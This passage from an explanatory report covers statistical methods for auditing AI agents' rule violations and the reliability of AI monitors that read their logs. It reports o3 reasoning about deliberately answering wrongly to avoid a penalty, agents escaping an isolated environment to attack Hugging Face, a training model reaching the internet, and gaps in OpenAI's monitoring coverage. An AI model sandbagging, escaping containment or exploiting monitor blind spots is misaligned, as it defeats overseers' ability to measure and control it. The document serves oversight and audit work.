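A large random sample can still contain very few runs from a small group. Suppose 2% of the shop's 100,000 runs are privileged, meaning that the agent has administrator rights. A random sample of 1,000 runs will contain about 20 privileged ones. If none of the 20 has a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate for privileged runs is still about 14%. If the agent broke a rule in 5% of privileged runs, the auditor would have a 36% chance of finding no violations in a sample of 20.

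She can avoid this by stratified sampling: dividing the runs into groups (strata) and drawing a random sample from each. If she reads 500 privileged and 500 routine runs and finds no violations among the privileged ones, the upper limit on their violation rate is about 0.6%. She still reads only 1,000 transcripts, but if she finds no violations among the routine runs, their limit is now 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

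The sample no longer has the same mix as the shop's work, so the auditor has to weight the results. Each privileged run in the sample represents 2,000/500, or 4, runs, and each routine run represents 98,000/500, or 196. Suppose she finds 25 violations among the privileged runs and one among the routine runs. The estimated total is 25 × 4 + 1 × 196 = 296 violations in 100,000 runs, a rate of about 0.3%. Dividing the 26 violations by the 1,000 transcripts would give 2.6%, nearly nine times the weighted estimate.

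*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used such weights in a study of security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes program code, that extend what an agent can do. Only 11.5% of the 31,132 skills contained code, but the researchers raised that share to 40% of their sample so that they could study flaws in the code. To estimate how common flaws were overall, they gave each skill with code a weight of 0.115/0.40, or 0.29, and each skill without code a weight of 0.885/0.60, or 1.48. (They applied a further weight for the website that offered the skill.)

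Stratified sampling can also make the overall estimate more precise. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) shows this for human checks of an AI model's document classifications. The gain depends on choosing suitable groups and dividing the checks well between them.

An auditor who wants an upper limit for each of many groups needs more runs from each. With ten groups and a 95% limit for each, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach 50%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which deals with search systems, handles this problem by dividing the 5% risk of error among the ten. Each group then gets a risk of 0.5%, so the auditor needs 528 clean runs instead of 299 to show that a group's rate is at most 1%.

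### Runs that resemble one another

The formulas treat runs as independent. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 runs from 20 deployments, 50 from each. Runs in the same deployment share instructions and permissions, so they may go wrong for the same reason. The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in the sample. For *m* runs per deployment and an intraclass correlation of *ρ* (the share of the variance that lies between deployments), it is:

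1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 50 runs per deployment and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The 1,000 runs therefore carry about as much information as 1,000/5.9, or 170, independent runs. If the auditor instead read five runs from each of 200 deployments, the design effect would be 1.4, and the 1,000 runs would carry about as much information as 710 independent ones.

Applying the rule of three to the 170 gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but Kaur cautions that this is only a rough approximation. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each deployment its own violation rate. If all 1,000 runs from the 20 deployments are clean, the limit under that model is about 0.9%, half the rough figure but three times the 0.3% for independent runs.

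Published results often omit the details needed for such a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not per response, because the report omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. About half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the chance of a harmful response clearly depended on the prompt.

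Hospital researchers face the same problem because patients in one hospital share its staff and procedures. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* describes a Swedish study that covered 28 of 72 hospitals, including every large hospital and a random selection of smaller ones. The researchers drew patient records at random. An AI auditor could similarly include every very large deployment and choose randomly among the others.

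The correction for shared deployments does not cover agents that influence each other, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* leaves this case as an open problem, because testers would first have to work out which agents depend on which.

### Random, stratified, risk-weighted and suspicion-led samples

Instead of dividing runs into a few groups, an auditor can give each run its own chance of selection. She might give a run with a large refund a 10% chance and a run without one a 0.5% chance. *AS 2315* accepts a similar method, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its size. She can then estimate the overall violation rate by weighting each violation she finds by the inverse of its chance of selection:

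estimated rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (1/*πᵢ*)

Here *N* is the total number of runs, *πᵢ* is run *i*'s chance of being sampled, and the sum covers only the sampled runs with a violation. If she finds 12 violations among the runs with a 10% chance and one among those with a 0.5% chance, the estimated total is 12 × 10 + 1 × 200 = 320, or 0.32% of 100,000 runs.

The one violation with a small chance of selection contributes more to the estimate than the other 12 combined, so the estimate would have been only 0.12% if she had missed it. Very small chances of selection make the estimate unstable, and a run with no chance of selection can never contribute to it.

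Auditors can also choose runs that look suspicious, such as those that led to complaints or that mention a known security flaw. They will often find more violations this way than in a random sample of the same size. But they usually can't say how likely each run was to attract suspicion, so they can't calculate weights.

| Selection | Chance of selection | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
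| Simple random | Equal for all runs | The overall rate, or an upper limit on it | Few runs from small groups |
| Stratified | Equal within each group | The rate in each group and, with weights, overall | The auditor has to know which groups matter |
| Risk-weighted | Known, and higher for riskier runs | The overall rate, with more violations to study | One violation in a low-risk run can dominate the estimate |
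| Suspicion-led | Unknown | That particular violations happened, and how | No rate and no upper limit |

Drug regulators' guidance similarly tells companies not to use the rate of voluntary reports from doctors and patients to decide how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Pooling targeted and random picks without weights gives a rate that describes neither ordinary traffic nor the targeted cases. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand people from long conversations, contains some messages that researchers drew in proportion to ordinary traffic and others that they picked because answering them probably required memory of earlier conversations. The researchers therefore calculate rates for ordinary traffic only from the proportional part, where 3.4% of messages referred to something much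 earlier. A separate check of 11,369 messages gave 3.7%.

### Why part of the sample should be random

Even an auditor who is looking for known problems should choose part of her sample at random, because targeted searches find the kinds of violation someone thought to look for. A random sample of 299 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given kind of violation that occurs in at least 1% of runs, whether or not anyone suspected it. If she can read 1,000 transcripts, she might choose 300 at random from all runs, take 500 from privileged runs and use the other 200 to check specific suspicions.

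The random part also shows whether the search covers the right places. In the Hugging Face investigation, a random sample of messages showed how much OpenAI's first search had missed.

The PCAOB considered a similar change to its inspections of auditing firms. Whitehouse (2015) reported in Compliance Week that the board was studying whether to randomly select some of the audits it inspects. Its chairman, James Doty, suggested that this could help it judge how widespread deficiencies were.

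Under *AS 2315*, auditors should examine an item individually if they can't justify the risk of missing it, and sample only from the rest. By this rule, the shop's auditor might read every run in which the agent deleted data.

### Who chooses the sample

A company can make a poor agent look good by choosing which runs the auditor sees. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 runs contain violations, and the staff already know about 900 of them. If they leave those 900 out of the list they give the auditor, only about 0.1% of the remaining runs contain a violation. A random sample of 299 runs from the shortened list has a 74% chance of containing no violations, compared with 5% for the full list.

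The auditor should draw the sample herself and check that the list of runs is complete. *AS 2315* warns that auditors cannot find omitted transactions by sampling the recorded ones, and suggests sampling from another source, such as shipping documents. The refund agent's auditor could pick payments from the bank's records and look for the matching transcripts.

The company should not be able to predict the choice either. If the shop knows that the auditor always reads runs from the first Monday of the month, it can have staff supervise the agent closely on that day. CertPro, a firm that sells compliance services, describes companies that polish a few favourable examples, even though auditors make their own unpredictable selection from a full list. The shop's auditor could get the list after the month has ended and then pick runs using random numbers drawn at that point.

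The shop can also benefit from losing its worst transcripts if the auditor replaces every missing transcript with one that is available. *AS 2315* says that when an auditor tests whether a company follows its own procedures and can't examine a selected item, she should ordinarily count it as a failure. If five of 300 selected transcripts are missing and the other 295 are clean, she would report a failure rate of 1.7% instead of zero. The Swedish researchers expected about 10% of their hospital records to be unavailable or incomplete, so they selected extra ones. Selecting extras keeps the sample large enough, but it doesn't remove the bias if the missing records are worse than the others.

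A company may also try to dismiss a violation as a one-off. The Australian standard-setter AUASB's rules let an auditor treat an error as unrepresentative only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has made her highly certain that it does not affect the rest of the population. Otherwise she must assume that similar errors exist among the items she did not examine. In *AS 2315*'s example, an auditor who checks every twentieth item and finds $3,000 of overstatements projects $60,000 for the whole account. Likewise, the shop's managers could not remove a wrong refund from the estimate just by paying back the one customer whose transcript the auditor read.

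## How can an audit tell real differences between agents from chance?

Even a well-drawn sample can mislead an auditor who uses it to rank agents. Suppose a company runs the refund agent in 500 deployments, one per shop, and the auditor reads 400 runs from each. The agent's true violation rate is 1% in every shop, so she should expect four violations per deployment. By chance, about ten deployments will have nine or more violations, and about nine will have none. If the company rebuilds the ten with the most violations and copies the settings of the nine with none, it gains nothing, because all 500 are equally good.

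### A test for excess variation

The auditor can first check whether the 500 rates differ by more than chance would explain. For each deployment, she squares the gap between the observed and expected number of violations and divides it by the variance that chance alone would produce. She then adds up the results:

*X*² = Σ (*Oᵢ* − *Eᵢ*)² / (*Eᵢ*(1 − *p*))

Here *Oᵢ* is the observed number of violations in deployment *i*, *p* is the overall violation rate, and *Eᵢ* is the expected number of violations, which is *p* times the number of runs in that deployment. If all 500 deployments have the same true rate, the sum will be around 499 and has about a 5% chance of exceeding 552.

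Now suppose 20 deployments have a true rate of 4% and the other 480 have a rate of 0.875%. The overall rate is still 1%, but the sum will be around 1,250, about two and a half times what chance alone would produce. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion.

The test doesn't identify which deployments are bad, and it can miss a single bad one. If one deployment had a rate of 4% and the other 499 had 1%, the bad one would add only about 39 to the sum, which would usually stay below 552. Excess variation can also have causes other than the agents' behaviour, such as different tasks or a monitor that catches more violations in some shops than in others.

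### Funnel plots

A funnel plot can show which deployments have unusual violation rates. Each deployment is a point, with its number of runs on the horizontal axis and its violation rate on the vertical axis. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots*, which applies the method to prescription data, lists four components: an indicator, a target, a measure of precision and control limits. Here the indicator is the violation rate, the target is 1% and the measure of precision is the number of runs. A result outside the control limits counts as unusual. The limits get closer together as the number of runs increases, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

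Analysts often draw two pairs of limits. A deployment whose true rate is on target has at most a 5% chance of falling outside the inner pair and a 0.2% chance of falling outside the outer pair, split between the high and low sides. The table shows how many violations put a deployment above each upper limit.

| Runs | Expected violations | Violations to cross the inner limit | Violations to cross the outer limit |
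|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 (4%) | 6 (6%) |
| 400 | 4 | 9 (2.25%) | 12 (3%) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 121 (1.21%) | 133 (1.33%) |

A deployment with five violations in 100 runs has a 5% violation rate but is inside the outer limit. One with 150 violations in 10,000 runs has a rate of only 1.5% but is well outside it.

These counts come from exact binomial probabilities. The usual shortcut, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works poorly for rare events. With 400 runs, it would put the upper outer limit at about 2.5%, so 11 violations would cross it. An ordinary deployment would reach 11 nearly three times as often as intended.

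Uncorrected limits flag too many units when the true rates all differ a little. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) explains one remedy, which is to multiply the variance by an overdispersion factor estimated from the data. The paper compares this correction with two hierarchical models, using death rates from hospitals in England and Wales. For heart surgery, the three methods flagged three of 41 hospitals between them but agreed on only one. For a procedure that widens narrowed heart arteries, they flagged seven of 88 and agreed on two. The uncorrected limits flagged several more.

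The correction treats the typical amount of excess variation as acceptable, even if better management could remove it. In the uneven example, multiplying the variance by 2.5 raises the outer limit from 12 violations to 14, and the auditor would then expect to catch about 15 of the 20 bad deployments instead of 18. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research (REF), describes another correction, which stops the funnel from narrowing indefinitely, so even a very large deployment could be slightly worse than average without crossing a limit.

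A unit can also stay inside the limits every year and still have persistently worse results than others. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. Only four of 877 yearly results were above the widest limit, and about three quarters were inside the narrowest ones. Even among these, death rates differed systematically after adjustment for how ill the patients were. For two equally ill patients in two randomly chosen units, the odds of dying were typically about 13% higher in one than in the other. The team did not investigate the causes and cautions that a persistently high death rate does not prove poor care.

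A deployment with a true violation rate of 1.5% would cross the outer limit in only about 2% of monthly samples of 400 runs. Over a year, however, the auditor would expect 72 violations in 4,800 runs instead of 48, a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations. She should therefore plot cumulative results as well as monthly ones.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Even if all 500 deployments have a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one crosses the upper outer limit is about one in three. The auditor can allow for this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the deployments she flags.

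To keep it at or below 10%, she can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each deployment, she calculates a p-value, here the chance that a deployment with a true rate of 1% would have at least as many violations as she observed. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.1 × 1/500, the next with 0.1 × 2/500, and so on. She then finds the last p-value that does not exceed its threshold and flags the deployments with that p-value and all those before it.

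The number of violations a deployment needs to be flagged depends on the other deployments. If all 500 have a true rate of 1%, a single deployment needs 14 violations to be flagged, and about 96% of the time the procedure flags no deployments. In the uneven example, 11 violations are usually enough, because the bad deployments take the first ranks and the thresholds are looser at later ranks. The table compares the expected results.

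| Rule | Flagged if all have a rate of 1% | Bad deployments flagged, out of 20 | Other deployments flagged, out of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more violations | 10.4 | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Twelve or more violations | 0.4 | 17.6 | 0.1 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | Under 0.1 | 18.5 | 0.5 |

The best rule depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Termorshuizen and colleagues note that hospital registries often choose wide limits because a public label as an outlier can damage reputations and careers. If a flag only leads an auditor to read more transcripts, she can accept more false alarms.

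She can also draw a fresh sample of 400 runs from each flagged deployment. An ordinary deployment has about a 2% chance of reaching nine violations again, while one with a true rate of 4% has a 98% chance.

### Partial pooling

The auditor may also want to estimate each deployment's violation rate. The observed rate is unreliable for small deployments, but giving every deployment the overall average would hide the bad ones. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses a hierarchical model to estimate the deployments' rates and the spread between them together. The model pulls each observed rate towards the average, and pulls the rates of small deployments the most.

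In the uneven example, the variance of the true rates is 0.0000375. Under a common version of the model, in which the rates follow a beta distribution, the overall average then counts for as much as 0.0099/0.0000375 − 1, or 263, runs. For a deployment with *v* violations in *n* runs, the estimate is:

estimated rate = (*v* + 263 × 0.01) / (*n* + 263)

| Runs | Violations | Observed rate | Estimated rate |
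|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 16 | 4% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 3.9% |

For the deployment with 50 runs, the low estimate is usually reasonable. About five in six deployments with two violations in 50 runs would be ordinary ones that had this many by chance. But the other one in six would have a true rate of 4%, which the model would understate by more than half. The auditor should therefore report the observed counts next to the estimates and read more runs from small deployments with high observed rates.

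The estimate of 2.8% for 400 runs is also too low because a single beta distribution can't represent 480 deployments at one rate and 20 at another. A deployment with 16 violations in 400 runs is almost certainly one of the 20 bad ones, which have a true rate of 4%, but the model pulls its estimate too far below that. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead combines up to four beta distributions, which can represent separate clusters.

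They tested the method on repeated answers to mathematics and science questions. They used five attempts per question to estimate measures of success over 60 attempts, such as the probability that all 60 succeed. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a simple calculation from each question's observed success rate. But the procedure always chose a single distribution for these questions, so the gain did not come from finding clusters. On a test with only 30 questions, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Direct calculation was more accurate whenever there were enough attempts to use it.

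Such models are also useful for agent tests, where each attempt can be expensive. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the AI Security Institute's version, which handles attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. They recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and argue that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the rates together. However, the analyst has to choose starting assumptions and check that the model fits.

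*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on question-answering tests and one agent test. The methods that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased results and could make models appear to differ when they did not. On the agent test, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. This stability is useful but doesn't prove the estimates are accurate, because pulling every estimate towards an average makes it more stable even when the average is wrong for that case.

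### Comparing similar cases

Deployments also receive different tasks. The asylum court in Miami assigned nearly all cases to judges at random, but each shop's agent gets whatever complaints that shop's customers bring. The auditor can adjust for this as hospital analysts do. Pavlou and colleagues add up each patient's predicted risk of death to get a hospital's expected deaths, then divide the observed deaths by the expected deaths.

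Suppose privileged runs normally have a violation rate of 5% and routine runs have 0.5%. Shop X has 100 privileged and 300 routine runs, so the auditor expects 6.5 violations. If she finds eight, that is 1.2 times the expected number, and chance alone would produce at least eight about a third of the time. Shop Y has 400 routine runs, so she expects two violations. If she finds six, that is three times the expected number, and chance alone would produce at least six less than 2% of the time. Shop Y's agent is therefore more likely to have a problem, even though its raw violation rate is lower, at 1.5% against 2%.

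She should adjust only for conditions that the agent did not create. If the agent in shop X keeps asking staff for administrator rights it does not need, classing those runs as privileged hides the behaviour she is trying to find. Selecting runs by their results is also risky. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* cautions that measuring consistency only among runs with a genuine attempt can bias the result, so it reports the figures with and without this restriction.

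### Comparing police officers with their colleagues

Researchers who study police stops face the same difficulty. An officer in a mostly black neighbourhood will probably stop more black people than one elsewhere, even if both treat people alike. *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) therefore compares each officer with similar colleagues, using data on 500,000 pedestrian stops in New York City in 2006.

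For each officer, they weighted other officers' stops to match the officer's own in features such as place, time and assignment, a method called propensity score weighting. They then used a regression model to adjust for remaining differences. The combined estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that it is sound if either the weights or the regression model is right. Finally, they used the false discovery rate to decide whom to flag.

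An analysis of the 2,756 New York police officers who regularly stopped pedestrians (the count is from RAND's *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?*) flagged 15 who had stopped a substantially larger share of black or Hispanic people than the benchmark predicted. Five had stopped more black people than expected and ten more Hispanic people. Another 14 officers had stopped substantially fewer than expected. If all 2,756 officers had behaved alike, a test that did not correct for the number of officers, and had a 2.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one as high, would have flagged about 69.

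The method assumes that the recorded features capture every legitimate reason for one officer's stops to differ from another's. If an officer was looking for particular suspects and the data does not show it, the comparison is unfair. The method also assumes that colleagues are a suitable standard, so if all officers were equally biased, none would stand out.

The records must also be complete. The NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023) warns that officers do not document every stop, which limits any analysis of the recorded ones. An officer who leaves out his most questionable stops will look better than he should.

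Finally, the method needs enough stops per officer. The 2,756 officers made 54% of all stops, or roughly 100 each. The other 15,855 officers averaged about 15 stops each, which RAND considered too few for an accurate benchmark. The method may therefore have missed biased officers beyond the 15 it flagged.

An auditor can compare each shop's refund runs with runs at other shops that involve similar amounts, products and permissions. But if all 500 shops use the same model and it wrongly refuses the same kind of customer everywhere, no shop will stand out. To find that fault, she has to compare the decisions with the refund policy.

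### Rerunning the same task

An AI agent can repeat a task many times from the same starting point, so an auditor can change one feature, such as the customer's name or the agent's permissions, and keep everything else the same. Researchers can rarely test police officers this way, because an officer who faces the same situation twice will usually remember the first time.

Suppose she copies 1,000 past complaints into a test system and runs each once with ordinary permissions and once with administrator rights.

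| | Violation with administrator rights | No violation with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Violation with ordinary permissions | 60 | 6 |
| No violation with ordinary permissions | 24 | 910 |

The violation rate is 6.6% with ordinary permissions and 8.4% with administrator rights. If the two rates came from separate sets of complaints, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

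Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two agents on the same tasks. The test uses only the pairs with different outcomes, which here are 30 complaints. If administrator rights made no difference, those complaints should split about evenly. They split 24 to 6, so the test statistic is (|24 − 6| − 1)²/30, or 9.6. Chance would produce a value at least that high only about 0.2% of the time. Pairing helps because it removes the noise from complaints that are easy or hard under both sets of permissions.

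The auditor can run each complaint several times under both conditions, but still needs to test many different complaints. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where results vary much more between tasks than between repeats of the same task, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. For a paired comparison, the auditor should average the difference between conditions across each complaint's repeats, then treat each complaint as one independent case.

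Mustahsan and colleagues also argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. This seems too strict, because an agent can improve from a 95% to a 99% success rate on every task while the correlation stays at zero.

An auditor can also test whether the wording of the agent's instructions matters. Tironi and colleagues treat each version of a prompt as having its own success rate and estimate how much these rates vary. On three language tests, their estimates were closer to the full results than a comparable method's at every sample size they tried. However, their model does not account for all versions facing the same questions, and they did not vary other settings, such as tools or permissions.

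### What replay can miss

A replay can fail to reproduce the original situation. A parcel may have arrived since the complaint, or a web page that the agent read may have changed. An agent's instructions come from the task, the surrounding software and the model's provider. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this can make it hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. They also warn that small changes to prompts, software or computing budgets can reverse a test result.

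A replay may also need customer replies that the log doesn't contain. If the agent asks for a receipt in the replay but didn't in the original conversation, the auditor needs a person or an AI model to play the customer, and their replies may differ from the real customer's.

The provider may also have updated the model, and then the replay tests a different agent. Sometimes a replay is impossible, as with the deactivated OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Even if that model had still been available, the investigators would have had to run hundreds of agents together to reproduce what happened.

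An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3, an older OpenAI model, reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, which left its score unchanged. An agent that expects someone to check its refunds might follow the policy more closely in a replay than with real customers.

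To check for these problems, the auditor can replay a random sample of runs unchanged. If the agent broke a rule in 100 of 10,000 original runs but in only 20 of their replays, the test system does not reproduce the original conditions well enough. Matching rates are reassuring but don't prove that the system is accurate, because the violations could occur in different runs or two errors could cancel out.

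The sample for this check must also include runs that went right. If every run has an independent 1% risk of a violation, replaying 100 violating runs once each will produce only about one violation. The shop might conclude that it has fixed the agent, although nothing has changed. Replaying each of these runs 50 times would help the auditor separate complaints that the agent nearly always mishandles from those it mishandled by chance.

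## How reliable are the AI monitors that read the logs?

An auditor who compares 500 deployments on 400 runs each has 200,000 transcripts to check. In practice an AI monitor reads most of them, so the violation rates she compares depend on the violations it misses and the runs it flags by mistake.

### Alerts and violations

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of a million runs. Its monitor flags 80% of the runs with a violation (its recall) and 0.1% of the clean runs (its false-alarm rate). That comes to 80 runs with a violation and about 1,000 clean ones. The monitor's precision, the share of flagged runs that contain a violation, is 80/1,080, or about 7%.

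Precision is low because clean runs outnumber violating ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | Violating runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

An auditor who knows the recall *s* and the false-alarm rate *f* can work back from the share of runs flagged, *q*, to the true violation rate, *p*. The flagged runs consist of the violations the monitor caught and the clean runs it flagged by mistake:

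*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, *q* is 0.108%, so the corrected rate is 0.008%/79.9%, or 0.01%, which is the true rate. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor believed the false-alarm rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, she would estimate 225 violating runs per million instead of 100. If she believed it was 0.11%, she would get a negative number.

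When violations are rare, it is safer to have people read all the flagged runs, count the real violations and divide by the recall. Here that gives 80/0.8, or 100. This method doesn't need the false-alarm rate, but it still needs the recall, which is harder to measure because it depends on violations that nobody has found.

### The same reading for different agents

Recall can also differ between deployments. Suppose a laptop shop and a shoe shop each have 10,000 runs, and the monitor catches a much larger share of the violations in the laptop shop. The table ignores false alarms.

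| | Laptop shop | Shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 100 | 190 |
| True violation rate | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Recall | 95% | 50% |
| Violating runs flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Measured violation rate | 0.95% | 0.95% |

The shoe shop's agent breaks the rules almost twice as often, but a funnel plot would show two identical points. Correcting both rates with the monitor's overall recall doesn't reveal the difference. The monitor caught 190 of the 290 violations, or 66%, and dividing by that gives 1.45% for each shop, which is the average across the two shops but not the true rate of either. Unequal recall can also create a false difference. If both agents had a true rate of 1.9%, the monitor would report 1.8% for the laptop shop and 0.95% for the shoe shop.

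Recall is likely to vary for several reasons. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which agents attempted a second task alongside their assigned one while another model reviewed their actions. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the agent's model was relative to the monitor's. If the shoe shop switches its agent to a new model, the measured violation rate could therefore change even if the actual rate doesn't.

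*How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with less information often did better than those that saw all of an agent's reasoning and tool calls. A method called extract-and-evaluate, which filters the material, reduced the disadvantage of having more information. In one coding test with GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, as the monitor, it raised sabotage detection by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, but the benefit varied across settings. Monitors that read agents' reasoning were significantly more effective when the agents did not know about the monitors.

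The auditor can detect unequal recall by having people read runs that the monitor cleared. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen cleared runs from each shop, they should find about ten missed violations in the shoe shop and probably one or none in the laptop shop.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that one model could read another's written reasoning and catch it exploiting loopholes. By March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor saw everything an agent had received, written and done. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

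Monitoring has to cover a whole run, because actions that look harmless separately can add up to a violation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of entire runs before restoring limited access.

OpenAI described a much larger system on 29 October 2026. It uses little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the announcement. It first screens activity with activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal computations. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.

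If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the monitored agent's full history and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit reports that activity from OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer because the probes are so sensitive. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, since it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

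The monitors raise too many false alarms for OpenAI to alert staff around the clock about all kinds of work, according to Diario TI. The most urgent alerts usually reach the company's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but outside working hours it alerts staff only about the most advanced training. OpenAI has also turned off urgent notifications for internal coding agents. It is developing a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

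When a monitor flags a run during training, OpenAI keeps the run in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, to avoid teaching its models to hide their intentions. A model may therefore still be rewarded for the misbehaviour.

A version of the system covers some customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models. It can pause a conversation and alert the customer, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It covers only some of the ways customers connect to the models, and OpenAI's promises not to store certain customers' data can limit what it can monitor. A rate measured on internal agents is therefore weak evidence about customers' agents, even when both use the same model.

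### Checking what the monitor cleared

Auditors can estimate how many violations a monitor misses by reviewing a random sample of the runs it cleared, like OpenAI's 5%. Suppose a reviewer reads 5% of the cleared runs and finds ten violations. Each run in the sample represents 20 cleared runs, so the monitor missed about 200 violations. Because the estimate rests on only ten cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 96 to 368.

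If the monitor also correctly flagged 800 violating runs, its recall was about 800/1,000, or 80%. Because the number of missed violations is uncertain, recall could be anywhere from 68% to 89%. Even if the reviewer had found no violations in the sample, the monitor could have missed up to 58, because a 5% sample has about a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁸) of containing none of 58 violations.

The reviewer may miss violations too. If it catches only 80% of those it reads, the sample contained about 12.5 violations rather than ten, and the monitor missed about 250 in total. The auditor can measure the reviewer's recall by having people check some of the same runs. But if people overlook the same kind of violation as the reviewer, the estimate will still be too low by an unknown amount.

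The AI reviewer reads OpenAI's 5% sample, so the sample can reveal violations that the probes miss but not those that the reviewer misses. The sample also excludes runs from the internal coding agents, which bypass the probes. To check the reviewer, OpenAI would need people to read a random sample of the runs that the reviewer cleared.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can find unforeseen misbehaviour from users' reactions. This would help the online shop find customers whom its agent had wrongly refused a refund. It would be less useful for finding excessive refunds, since customers rarely complain about those.

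### A replay of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were not running on its internal hacking tests when the July attack began. OpenAI later tested its new system on transcripts of the attack. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment. In the real incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after escaping. OpenAI believes that such a warning would have given its staff time to stop them.

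The replay is good evidence that monitoring these tests would have been better than not monitoring them, but weak evidence of how many future attacks the system would catch. OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident and uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors. Changes that help a monitor catch a known attack may not help it catch unfamiliar ones. No independent group has published a check of the replay.

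A single success is also weak statistical evidence. A monitor that catches only 5% of attacks has a 5% chance of catching any one of them, so one caught attack gives a 95% lower confidence limit of 5% on recall. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 95%, the monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59 independent attacks that resemble those it will face in future. The July attack had about 700 participants, but they relied on shared discoveries and cannot count as 700 separate tests.

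The replay also can't show whether anyone would have acted on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert in the replay reached a team that knew what had happened, whereas staff in July would have had to pick it out from the false alarms.

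A live case provides somewhat better evidence, because nobody knew the answer in advance and a person did respond. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. But successes like this cannot show what share of escapes the system catches, because an escape it missed might never become known.

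### From the monitor to a human decision

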